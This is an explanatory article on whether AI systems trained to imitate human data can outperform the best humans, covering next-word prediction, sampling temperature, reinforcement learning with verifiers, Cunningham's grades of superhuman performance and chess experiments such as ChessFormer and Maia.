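# Whether AI trained to imitate human data can surpass the best humans

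## What does it mean to imitate human data, and to surpass the best humans?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. Many game-playing programs similarly started by learning to predict human players' moves. Both are examples of imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the choices found in recorded human behaviour. Can a system that learns this way become better than the best people, or will it level off somewhere near them? In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Tom Cunningham (2023) remarked that he could find little discussion of this question. Part of the difficulty is that current systems do more than imitate, and that "better than the best people" can mean at least five things.

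### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word) a probability. During training, the model makes a prediction at each position in a huge body of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook. Predicting well takes knowledge. In one of their examples, a model can reliably predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" only if it has learned some arithmetic.

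The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. At each position it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{true next word})$$

Suppose that in the training text, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by Canberra 70% of the time, Sydney 25% and Melbourne 5%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.36 where the text has Canberra, 1.39 where it has Sydney and 3.00 where it has Melbourne (using natural logarithms), for an average of 0.75. A model that puts 98% on Canberra and 1% on each of the others has a loss of only 0.02 on Canberra, but 4.61 on Sydney or Melbourne, and its average is 1.40. The second model is closer to the truth about Australia but worse at predicting the text, because the average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people write each word, including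 the wrong ones.

In real text, the surrounding words usually give some clue to whether the writer is a geographer or a tired student, and a good predictor uses that clue. But the target is still what a person would write next. The same is true of games, with a position in place of the unfinished sentence and a move in place of the next word. In that setting, researchers usually speak of a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The rule is normally a neural network.

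To produce text, the software picks a word according to the model's probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. The network computes a raw score for each word, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which has four candidate words after "So long and thanks for", the most likely word, "all", has a probability of .44 at a temperature of 1, .59 at 0.5 and .95 at 0.1. At 100, the four words are equally likely. At temperatures near zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Text written that way tends to be generic and repetitive, so developers mostly prefer some randomness.

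For questions with a right answer, though, lowering the temperature can change accuracy a lot without further training. In the Australian example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of Canberra from 70% to 88%. Near zero, the model gives the right answer every time, although three in ten of the people it learned from got it wrong. So a model that only imitates people can be more accurate than the average person it imitates. But if most people had written Sydney, a temperature near zero would have made the model answer Sydney every time.

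### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a different kind of signal. The model produces something, a procedure gives the result a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, $x$ for an output that the model itself generates and $R$ for the reward. In words: adjust the model so that its own outputs earn as much reward as possible on average. In cross-entropy training the examples come from a fixed record. Here they come from the model.

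Suppose a model is asked to write a short program, and a set of software tests checks whether the program works. The model writes 16 versions and three pass. Training raises the probability of the choices that led to those three and lowers the probability of the rest. This works even if no person has written or knows a correct version. The tests are an example of a verifier, which is any procedure that judges whether an answer is right. Researchers call this form of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a board game, the rules serve as the verifier because they determine who won, and a system can then improve through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Cunningham does not count self-play as imitation, because the ground truth (who won the game) does not depend on human judgement.

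A second difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is the situations in which the model is trained. While a model learns to predict text, the preceding words always come from the real text. When it later writes by itself, it builds on its own earlier words, and a mistake can lead to situations that the human data doesn't cover. Cunningham notes that this is a familiar weakness of imitation in tasks with many steps, where errors compound. Reinforcement learning trains the model in the situations that its own choices create.

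### The usual order of training

Developers of language models combine the two methods in a fairly standard order. They first pretrain a model to predict the next word in an enormous and varied collection of text, which produces a base model that is fluent and knowledgeable but not adapted to any particular job. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations, training it to predict good responses to instructions with the same cross-entropy loss and far fewer examples. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning.

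The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens with an emphasis on long documents. After that, the team fine-tuned it on demonstrations, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with RLVR. For the larger reasoning model, work on the base took about 47 of 56 days, and the later stages took about nine. Most of the machine time therefore went to imitation, but how much each stage contributed to the finished model's ability is harder to measure.

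Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations both train a model to imitate, but whom it imitates is less clear than it used to be. Cunningham observes that when companies pay people to write example answers, the training is still imitation, but it gives more weight to those writers, who may know less than the specialists whose work is in the pretraining text. Many demonstrations no longer come from people. The Olmo team used synthetic examples with long stretches of step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic's July 2026 description of Claude Opus 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its training material. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. If the other model was itself trained with reinforcement learning, the new model is imitating behavior that didn't come purely from humans.

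Training on human ratings falls between imitation and RLVR, the stage furthest from imitation. The model no longer copies what people write, but its reward still depends on what people like, and most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. The order of the stages can vary. Next-word prediction remains the standard objective for pretraining, but *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning during pretraining when it helps the model predict what follows.

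### How many attempts?

Because sampling is random, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a given problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

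$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 63%. This calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that people violate this assumption when they count the test cases of a single program as separate attempts.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Simply plugging in the observed success rate gives results that are too low on average, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of answers, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and work out how often a random handful of $k$ would include at least one of them:

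$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four answers, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, this gives 50%, against 44% from the simple formula.

A high pass@k is very useful with a verifier, but of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the $k$ answers is right. The measure also separates two kinds of improvement that a single-attempt score does not distinguish. Training might raise the chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 60%, or it might raise it from zero to something above zero. A problem with $p = 0$ stays unsolved however large $k$ is. Researchers call the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts its coverage.

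### Better than whom?

Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. He measures error as the squared distance between an answer and the truth, averaged over many questions. An invented example shows how much the grades can differ. Ana, Ben and Chloe each estimate two lengths, both of which are 100 metres long.

| | First length | Second length | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
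| Ana | 101 | 120 | 200.5 |
| Ben | 80 | 99 | 200.5 |
| Chloe | 106 | 94 | 36 |
| Average of the three answers | 95.7 | 104.3 | 18.8 |
| Best answer to each question | 101 | 99 | 1 |

A machine meets the weak grade if its error is no larger than the average of the three people's errors, here about 146. For the medium grade, it must match their averaged answer, which has an error of 18.8. For the strong grade, it must match the best single person, Chloe, whose error is 36. For the super-strong grade, it must match whoever came closest to the truth on each question, which here means an error of 1.

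Cunningham points out that the medium and strong grades have no fixed order. Averaging beats Chloe in the table because the errors partly cancel. If all three people had missed by the same distances but always overestimated, the averaged answer would have been 109 both times, with an error of 81, and Chloe would have done much better. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades by cancelling noise and pooling the knowledge of different specialists. He finds the super-strong grade the most interesting, and expects it to take more than that.

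All four grades depend on which people are in the table. *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024) uses its title word for a model that outperforms the experts whose data it learned from. Its chess models did so after training only on the games of weak players, but they ended up about as strong as an average player, well below a grandmaster. Beating the people in the training data is a different achievement from beating the best people alive, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

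Some tests cannot show that a model has surpassed humans. If an image-recognition benchmark is graded against human labels, a model loses marks when it correctly identifies something the labellers missed. Cunningham proposes building tests from things whose nature is known independently, for instance by blurring photographs after someone has established what is in them. This may not be possible for the meaning of an ordinary sentence, since its meaning is more or less what competent readers take it to be.

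A fifth standard, beyond those on Cunningham's list, is to do better than a group of experts who have time and tools. Even the super-strong grade only takes the best of many separate answers, whereas a research team can divide up the work, run experiments, write software and argue for a year. The human frontier is the best that any person or group has managed at a task, and in science and engineering a group has usually set it. Anthropic uses roughly this kind of threshold in its risk assessments, asking whether a model could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields such as energy, robotics and AI itself. It judged that Claude Opus 5 had not met this threshold, because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its research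 staff, especially the senior ones. This is a company's judgement about its own product, and it concerns speed as much as quality, but it shows how much more the fifth standard demands than a high test score.

### What the text already contains

People also reach the frontier by building on what earlier generations learned. Anthropologists and biologists call this build-up of knowledge and skill cumulative culture. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives four conditions for it: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change from them, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that the improvements add up. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, which turns forward without slipping back. Cumulative culture can produce things that no one person could invent. The standard example, from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson,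 is the knowledge of edible plants, water, tracking and arrow poison on which the !Kung San of the Kalahari depend. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory studies in which chains of participants hand on and modify objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Performance can improve along the chain even though nobody understands why a change helps. Written text holds much of what this process has produced, so a model trained on it starts from the results of many generations.

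One reading of that fact is that what a model inherits from people also limits it. Its training target is what people write, so more data and computing power would bring it closer to the best human work but not past it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with print and libraries, as a means of using what other people have accumulated, and adds that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". David Silver, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, said in a talk in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems" (Physics World, 2025).

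On the other reading, what a model inherits from human culture is a starting point. Each person spends decades absorbing a small part of that culture before adding anything to it, whereas a model has already absorbed much of it, across every field, when reinforcement learning begins. It might then need only modest further training to surpass the best humans. Farrell and colleagues also leave some room for this reading, since they expect that large models could find patterns in human writing that no individual can see.

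## Why might a model that predicts people be limited to what people can do?

The argument for a ceiling has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each word or play each move.
2. A model that matches people perfectly performs as well as they do.
3. So imitation alone cannot take a model past the people it imitates.

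Premise 1 is a mathematical fact about the loss. The disagreement is about Premise 2, which is vague because "as well as they do" could refer to the average person or the best one. Zhang and Malach prove a precise version in which, under their assumptions, a perfect imitator only reaches the average.

### A ceiling at the average

Their set-up has $k$ experts. Expert $i$ is a policy $f_i(y|x)$, where $x$ is the input (a chess position, say) and $y$ the output (a move). For every input in the training data, a random draw with equal chances decides which expert supplies the output. The data therefore follow the average of the experts' probabilities:

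$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

A learner with unlimited data and complete freedom in what it can represent minimises the loss by learning exactly $\bar f$. Now give each output a reward $r(x,y)$, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns on some set of test inputs. Doubling the probability of an output doubles what it contributes to $R$, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their rewards:

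$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect imitator's score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. So for any experts and any test inputs, at least one expert does at least as well as the perfect imitator (Zhang and Malach, Proposition 1).

Suppose Dana and Eli solve chess puzzles, half of them endgames and half middlegames. The table gives each player's chance of finding the best move.

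| | Endgames | Middlegames | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Eli | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Perfect imitator, equal shares of the data | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Perfect imitator, each player supplying 90% of the answers in their stronger area | 84% | 68% | 76% |

In the third row, the imitator answers like Dana half the time and like Eli half the time, whatever the puzzle, and scores ten points lower than Dana. In the last row, Dana supplies nine in ten of the endgame answers and Eli nine in ten of the middlegame answers, and plain imitation scores higher than either of them. Zhang and Malach mention that unequal weighting might allow this but leave the analysis to later work. Real text is probably somewhere between the two rows. Geographers write more about geography than other people do, but plenty of people write confidently about things they don't understand.

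The proposition also assumes that all the experts face the same inputs and that every input has some chance of appearing in the training data. In chess this is unrealistic after about move 15, when most positions are new and the model has to generalise from similar ones. Another assumption is that the reward is for a single answer. If Dana and the equal-shares imitator each get five independent tries at every puzzle, and a checker picks out a correct answer if there is one, the imitator solves 99.0% and Dana 98.4%, because Dana's weakness in middlegames now loses more puzzles than the imitator's mediocrity everywhere. Finally, the proposition covers only sampling at a temperature of 1, which uses the learned probabilities unchanged. Zhang and Malach go on to show that a model can outperform all its experts at a lower temperature.

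The theorem is correct, but its limit is easy to escape. Lowering the sampling temperature lets a model escape it by removing errors, but Zhang and Malach say this is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. A defender of the ceiling could give up Proposition 1 and still hold that imitation never produces anything new.

### Silver and Sutton's case

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently. But they think imitation "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks.

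They write that the sources good enough to improve a strong model have mostly been used up or soon will be, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. A shortage of data could hold a model back, but it could do so well below human level or well above it, so it gives little reason to expect a ceiling at any particular level. Their other argument, which bears directly on the ceiling, is that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand.

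Silver and Sutton extend the argument to training on human ratings. If an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has tried it, the model learns to do what the expert expects to work, and it cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They call this ceiling "impenetrable". They accept people as a source of reward when those people report what happened. They think someone who has eaten a cake and says whether it was tasty provides a better signal than an expert who judges the recipe on paper.

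Silver and Sutton give a historical example. An agent trained to reason from the human thought and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, the belief that natural objects have spirits. With material from 1,000 years ago, it might have reasoned in terms of God, from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People got from each way of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds based on the results. Silver and Sutton write that an agent without this contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

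This is a strong argument against expecting a model to reach new physics just by matching old books more closely. But people could perhaps have learned more from the old books than they did. No scholar in 1725 had read everything in print or could keep it all in mind at once, and we don't know how far a much better reader could have got without the new experiments that people needed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Training such a model would be a good test.

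### Models that stop in 1930

Researchers can run such a test by training a new model only on old documents. Prompting a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this does not reliably remove what the model learned from later text. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

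One experiment measured how improbable a language model with a 1930 training cutoff rated short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The model rated events after 1930 as more improbable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the trend levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cutoff dates of several historical models. The view that a model can't surpass the people it imitates predicts this rise, but so does almost any other view, because the events of the 1960s would have surprised everybody alive in 1930.

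A programming test is more informative, since a good enough reasoner could work out the answers from examples. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

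That result is a real but very small generalisation from text written before digital computers. It is doubtful evidence of a ceiling, because 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and nobody expects a web-trained model of that size to make great discoveries either. Some later text also slipped through the filters, and the model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations, so even its modest successes may be partly due to material it should not have seen. Answering Hassabis's question would require a much larger model and cleaner data.

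### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, raises another objection to the ceiling argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that a predictor may need more ability than the person who wrote the text, because the order of the words can make a text harder to predict than to write.

Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list could start with 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it. A computer can easily multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but factoring their product can be infeasible. Yudkowsky's other example of this kind uses a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string that is easy to compute and, if the function is well designed, practically impossible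 to reverse. Anyone can hash a sentence and print the hash before the sentence, but a model would have to reverse the hash to predict the sentence.

Ordinary text is also often harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that the scientists may have been unable to guess before the experiment. News reports describe events that nobody foresaw. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

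This is consistent with Proposition 1, because an "expert" in its proof is any rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given an input, and need not be a person. When the hash comes before the sentence, the rule that describes the page always produces the right sentence, although the page's author could never have recovered it from the hash. A perfect predictor is limited to the level of the text, which in such cases is far above the level of its author. Premise 2 wrongly treats the two levels as the same.

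No real model is a perfect predictor, so the difficulty of the training task doesn't determine how much a model learns. This holds even if the task is harder than being a human, which Yudkowsky calls "naked mathematical truth". Adding an unsolved problem to a school exam makes the exam harder without teaching the pupils anything. Similarly, a competent cryptographer designs a hash function so that nobody can reverse it with any realistic amount of computing. A model that has to predict the text behind a hash in training will spread its probability over many possible sentences and incur a loss.

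Readers raised this objection when LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, later reviewed it. One agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but called the reasoning "locally invalid". Others read the post more narrowly, as claiming only that the prediction objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. That narrower claim is right, and it means that training on human text doesn't logically limit a model to human ability, though a given model may still not exceed that level in practice.

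Even if a model learns to do more than the people it predicts, its output can still be limited to what they would do. One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows this. Someone who knows you well enough to foresee your mistakes could play you on stage, and would then make those mistakes on purpose. The actor may be much cleverer than you, but the audience couldn't tell from the performance. Similarly, a chess model might learn to recognise exactly the positions in which a weak player overlooks a threat. When it continues that player's game, it will make the same mistake, because that is the accurate prediction. If the preceding text suggests an ordinary person is answering, a perfect predictor gives an ordinary person's answer, whatever it had to learn to do so.

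What a model learns from prediction alone may still matter for finished products, though another reviewer remarked that the question was becoming academic because developers now add synthetic data and human feedback. If prediction has already built abilities that the model doesn't normally display, later training can bring out those abilities and needs to add less.

### Text from machines and instruments

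Some of the text people publish on the web contains results that no unaided person could produce. The best chess programs beat every human player, and many of their games are online. To predict those games perfectly, a model would have to find the programs' moves. Other pages contain satellite measurements, gene sequences, or tables that took a supercomputer weeks to calculate.

A model that perfectly imitated a top chess program would beat the best people without playing better than the program it copied. Zhang and Malach found the reverse, in models that beat the players in their data but remained far below the best people. Silver and Sutton could answer that people already have the chess program's moves, just as they already have a satellite's readings. Copying them could make a model superhuman at chess, but it would add nothing to what people can do with their machines.

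### Asking for someone wiser

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that with a good enough network, one could ask, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Even if no such person exists, he thought the network could extrapolate from ordinary people, because predicting people well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what they do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

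Asking a model to imitate an imaginary person seems most likely to work when that person combines qualities that real people have separately. A model that has learned how careful statisticians write and how experienced doctors write can draw on both when asked for a doctor who is also a careful statistician. Asking for someone more capable than any human is riskier, because the training data contain no such person and the loss has never corrected the model's guesses about one. The data do contain a lot of fiction about geniuses, mostly by authors who were not geniuses, so the most probable continuation of "the wisest woman in the world replied" may be something that sounds wise but isn't.

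A cleaner test would be to train a model on chess games labeled with the players' ratings, leaving out everyone rated above 1500, and then ask it for a game between players rated 2500. Zhang and Malach gave their models no ratings during training, so their results don't show how a model would play when asked for a higher rating than any it had seen.

### The structure behind the data

Sutskever's reply assumes that a predictor learns the process that produced the text. Some AI alignment researchers have developed this idea into what they call the simulators view. They compare a language model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the objects that obey those laws. A person who has watched many objects move can work out the laws and apply them to situations that never occurred. On this view, a model can learn the structure behind all the examples in a dataset, so the best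 single example doesn't limit what it can learn.

Suppose people throw balls at 20 metres per second over level ground, at angles of 20, 30, 60 and 70 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, the longest throws, at 30 and 60 degrees, travel about 35 metres. A model that learned the law of motion from a record of these throws could work out that a throw at 45 degrees, which nobody tried, would go about 41 metres. The record therefore contains the information needed to beat every throw in it.

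Even if a model can predict the result of a better throw, it may not suggest one. Asked how a person would throw the ball, it should still answer with one of the four usual angles. It would find a better angle only if it compared the results of different angles, or if someone gave it the distance first and asked for the angle. Records sometimes come in that order, as when a page states who won a chess game before it lists the moves. But training has not checked the model's answer to a request for 41 metres, so the answer will be right only if the model has learned the actual law, and not a rule of thumb that happens to fit the four angles.

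Several laws often fit the same data equally well, and Silver and Sutton's historical example best supports this point. In 1725 no instrument could measure the small differences between the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, so even a model that learned everything it could from the observations of the time would have had no evidence favouring Einstein. By 1911, astronomers had recorded a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain and general relativity later did. Hassabis's test is therefore reasonable for 1911, but a model limited to data from 1725 would have had almost no chance of passing it.

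## How did chess models beat every player they learned from?

Zhang and Malach's proof that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best expert applies only at a temperature of 1. At temperatures near zero, an imitator can beat every player in its data, because always picking the most likely move removes the random part of the players' errors, an effect called denoising.

### A vote among players

Suppose a chess position has five legal moves, one of which is best. Every player in the training data plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other four, so each wrong move has a probability of 15%. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 64% of the time. Near zero, it does so almost every time, because the players' errors are split among four moves and each is less common than the best move, even though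 the players are wrong more often than they are right.

In a variation of this example, one of the wrong moves is a tempting capture that loses the queen. Half the players always make that capture, and the other half play as before.

| | Errors spread evenly | Half the players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best move | 40% | 20% |
| Probability of the tempting capture | 15% | 57.5% |
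| Probability of each other move | 15% | 7.5% |
| Imitator finds the best move, temperature 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Imitator finds the best move, temperature near zero | 100% | 0% |

In the example where the players share a blunder, lowering the temperature makes the model worse, because its chance of playing the best move falls from one in five to zero.

Zhang and Malach compare denoising to a novice who plays in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000 and always follows the loudest suggestion. Each player blunders several times a game, but most of them rarely blunder at the same moment, so the novice plays better than anyone in the audience. Voting can also filter out excellent moves, however. If one player in ten sees a brilliant sacrifice and the other nine prefer the same decent, ordinary move, the novice will never play the sacrifice.

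### When is a low temperature enough?

Write $\hat f_\tau$ for the imitator at temperature $\tau$, and $\hat f_{\max}$ for the imitator that always takes its top choice. As before, $R$ is average reward and $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the experts. Proposition 2 in Zhang and Malach states that

$$R(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

holds if and only if there is some temperature $\tau$ between 0 and 1 such that

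$$R(\hat f_{\tau'}) > \max_i R(f_i) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le \tau' \le \tau$$

If always taking the top choice beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature, and vice versa. This is because, as the temperature falls towards zero, the imitator's probabilities approach those of always taking the top choice, so the rewards of the two strategies converge too. The result doesn't establish when the top choice is good, but Propositions 3 and 4 give two cases where it is.

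Proposition 3 needs only one expert, who knows the best move but is erratic. With probability $\rho$ the expert picks at random among all $|\mathcal{Y}|$ available moves, and otherwise plays the best one:

$$f_\rho(y|x) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|} + (1-\rho)\, f^*(y|x)$$

Here $f^*$ is a perfect player. The players in the first column of the table fit this formula with $\rho = 0.75$. Random picks give every move a 15% chance, and the best move gets another 25%. For any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the best move is the most likely one, so at a low enough temperature the imitator beats the expert. Denoising therefore works even when a model learns from only one person, whom it can beat by always doing what that person does most often.

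In Proposition 4, there are $k$ experts and $k$ kinds of position. Each expert plays perfectly in one kind and guesses at random in the rest. In any position, the guessing experts contribute a probability of $(1 - 1/k)/|\mathcal{Y}|$ to each move in the imitator's distribution, and the specialist adds $1/k$ to the best move. The imitator therefore beats every expert at a low enough temperature, as long as the test includes at least two kinds of position.

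With ten experts and five possible moves, the best move gets 28% of the vote and each of the others gets 18%. One specialist decides the vote because the other nine experts spread their guesses evenly. But if the nine play the same natural-looking wrong move a third of the time, and each of the other four moves a sixth of the time, the wrong move gets 30% and the best move only 25%. Real players who don't understand a position usually play what looks natural instead of choosing at random, so this proposition is probably a poor description of chess.

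### Three models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and Malach trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They started with about a billion games from January to October 2023 and trained three models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, each named for the highest player rating allowed in its training games. The models read the games as text, one character at a time, and weren't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, so even playing legal moves took some skill.

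The team rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, at three of its weaker settings. To rate those settings, the team first had them play several hundred games on Lichess against bots with known ratings, which put level 1 at about 1550, level 3 at 1840 and level 5 at 2140. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

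At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives roughly 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so ChessFormer 1000 was much better than the best players it had learned from. ChessFormer 1500 only reached about the level of the best players in its data.

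The team also looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the low temperature against Stockfish level 1. At each of the model's turns, they sampled 100 alternative moves at a temperature of 1, and Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in most positions but exceeded five points in some. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for a while and then make one terrible move. In one of the paper's examples, Black's rook is pinned to the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model's probability concentrates on that move.

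Real chess is much messier than the five-move example. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to only 30%. Some of the other 70% were probably fine, since many positions have several good moves. But if players' errors were mostly random, lowering the temperature should have made the model match Stockfish much more often.

### Why did the third model stop at 1500?

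Zhang and Malach's explanation is that the games of players rated below 1500 aren't varied enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an erratic 2000-rated one. What separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one is mostly understanding, which other 1500-rated players also lack.

They tested this by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. It was highest for the data capped at 1000 and lowest for the data capped at 1500. They also ran a small simulation in which five imperfect labellers sorted random points into ten classes. A simple model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when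 the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low.

This supports the explanation only weakly, because there are just three datasets and positions that occur that often come mostly from openings and endgames. Variety also isn't enough on its own. In the five-move example, adding the shared blunder lowers the normalised entropy only from 0.93 to 0.76, but it makes the top choice disastrous.

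ChessFormer 1500 is a small network that plays without a board, but its size is probably not why it failed to get much beyond 1500. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) trained the three ChessFormers further on grandmasters' games, and did the same with a network of equal size that had originally learned from Lichess games without a rating cap. The versions built on that network played clearly better, although the original training of the two kinds of model also differed in ways other than the rating cap.

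### Maia

The idea for these experiments came from an earlier project that aimed to predict ordinary people's moves, not to build a strong player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so it is in effect an imitator at temperature zero. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the network trained on the 1100 band had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, about 300 points above the players it learned from.

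Two other results for Maia fit the denoising account. First, most of the networks were best at predicting the moves of players rated slightly above those they were trained on. The network trained on players rated in the 1100s, for example, was most accurate for players in the 1200s. This would make sense if the most popular move among weak players is often the move a somewhat better player would make. Second, the networks trained on the lowest and highest bands, 800 points apart, chose the same move in 65% of positions. Much of the difference between weak and strong amateurs therefore seems to be how often they depart from the same usual moves.

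The size of Maia's gain depends on its opponents. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), Maia played people on Lichess, always using the network closest to the opponent's rating. It performed at only 1251 against players rated around 1100. Against players rated around 2500, the network trained on players rated in the 1900s performed at 2138. The second figure is a rough estimate from games that Maia mostly lost, but it suggests that denoising can still help above 1500.

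Twelve million games, the number behind each Maia network, are also enough for Leela, a program that learns by self-play, to go from random moves to superhuman strength. Later versions of Maia are still designed to predict people. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the newest, Maia-3, which takes the players' ratings into account when it predicts their moves. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the ChessFormer models.)

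### Imitating stronger players

A rating of 1500 is roughly average on Lichess, where the mean in 2020 was 1525 and one player in ten was above 2000. Grandmasters start at around 2500, and a player rated 1500 should score about 0.3% against one. Although ChessFormer 1000 beat every player in its training data, it would lose to about half the players on Lichess.

The study that tested Maia against people suggests that starting with better players would not produce the same 500-point gain. It mainly examined Allie, a 355-million-parameter network that learned from 91 million human games and can adjust its play to a requested rating. When asked to play like a 2500-rated player against opponents of that strength, Allie performed at 2136 with ordinary sampling and at 2260 when it always took its top choice. Lowering the temperature this way therefore gained about 120 points but left Allie 240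 points short of the players it was imitating.

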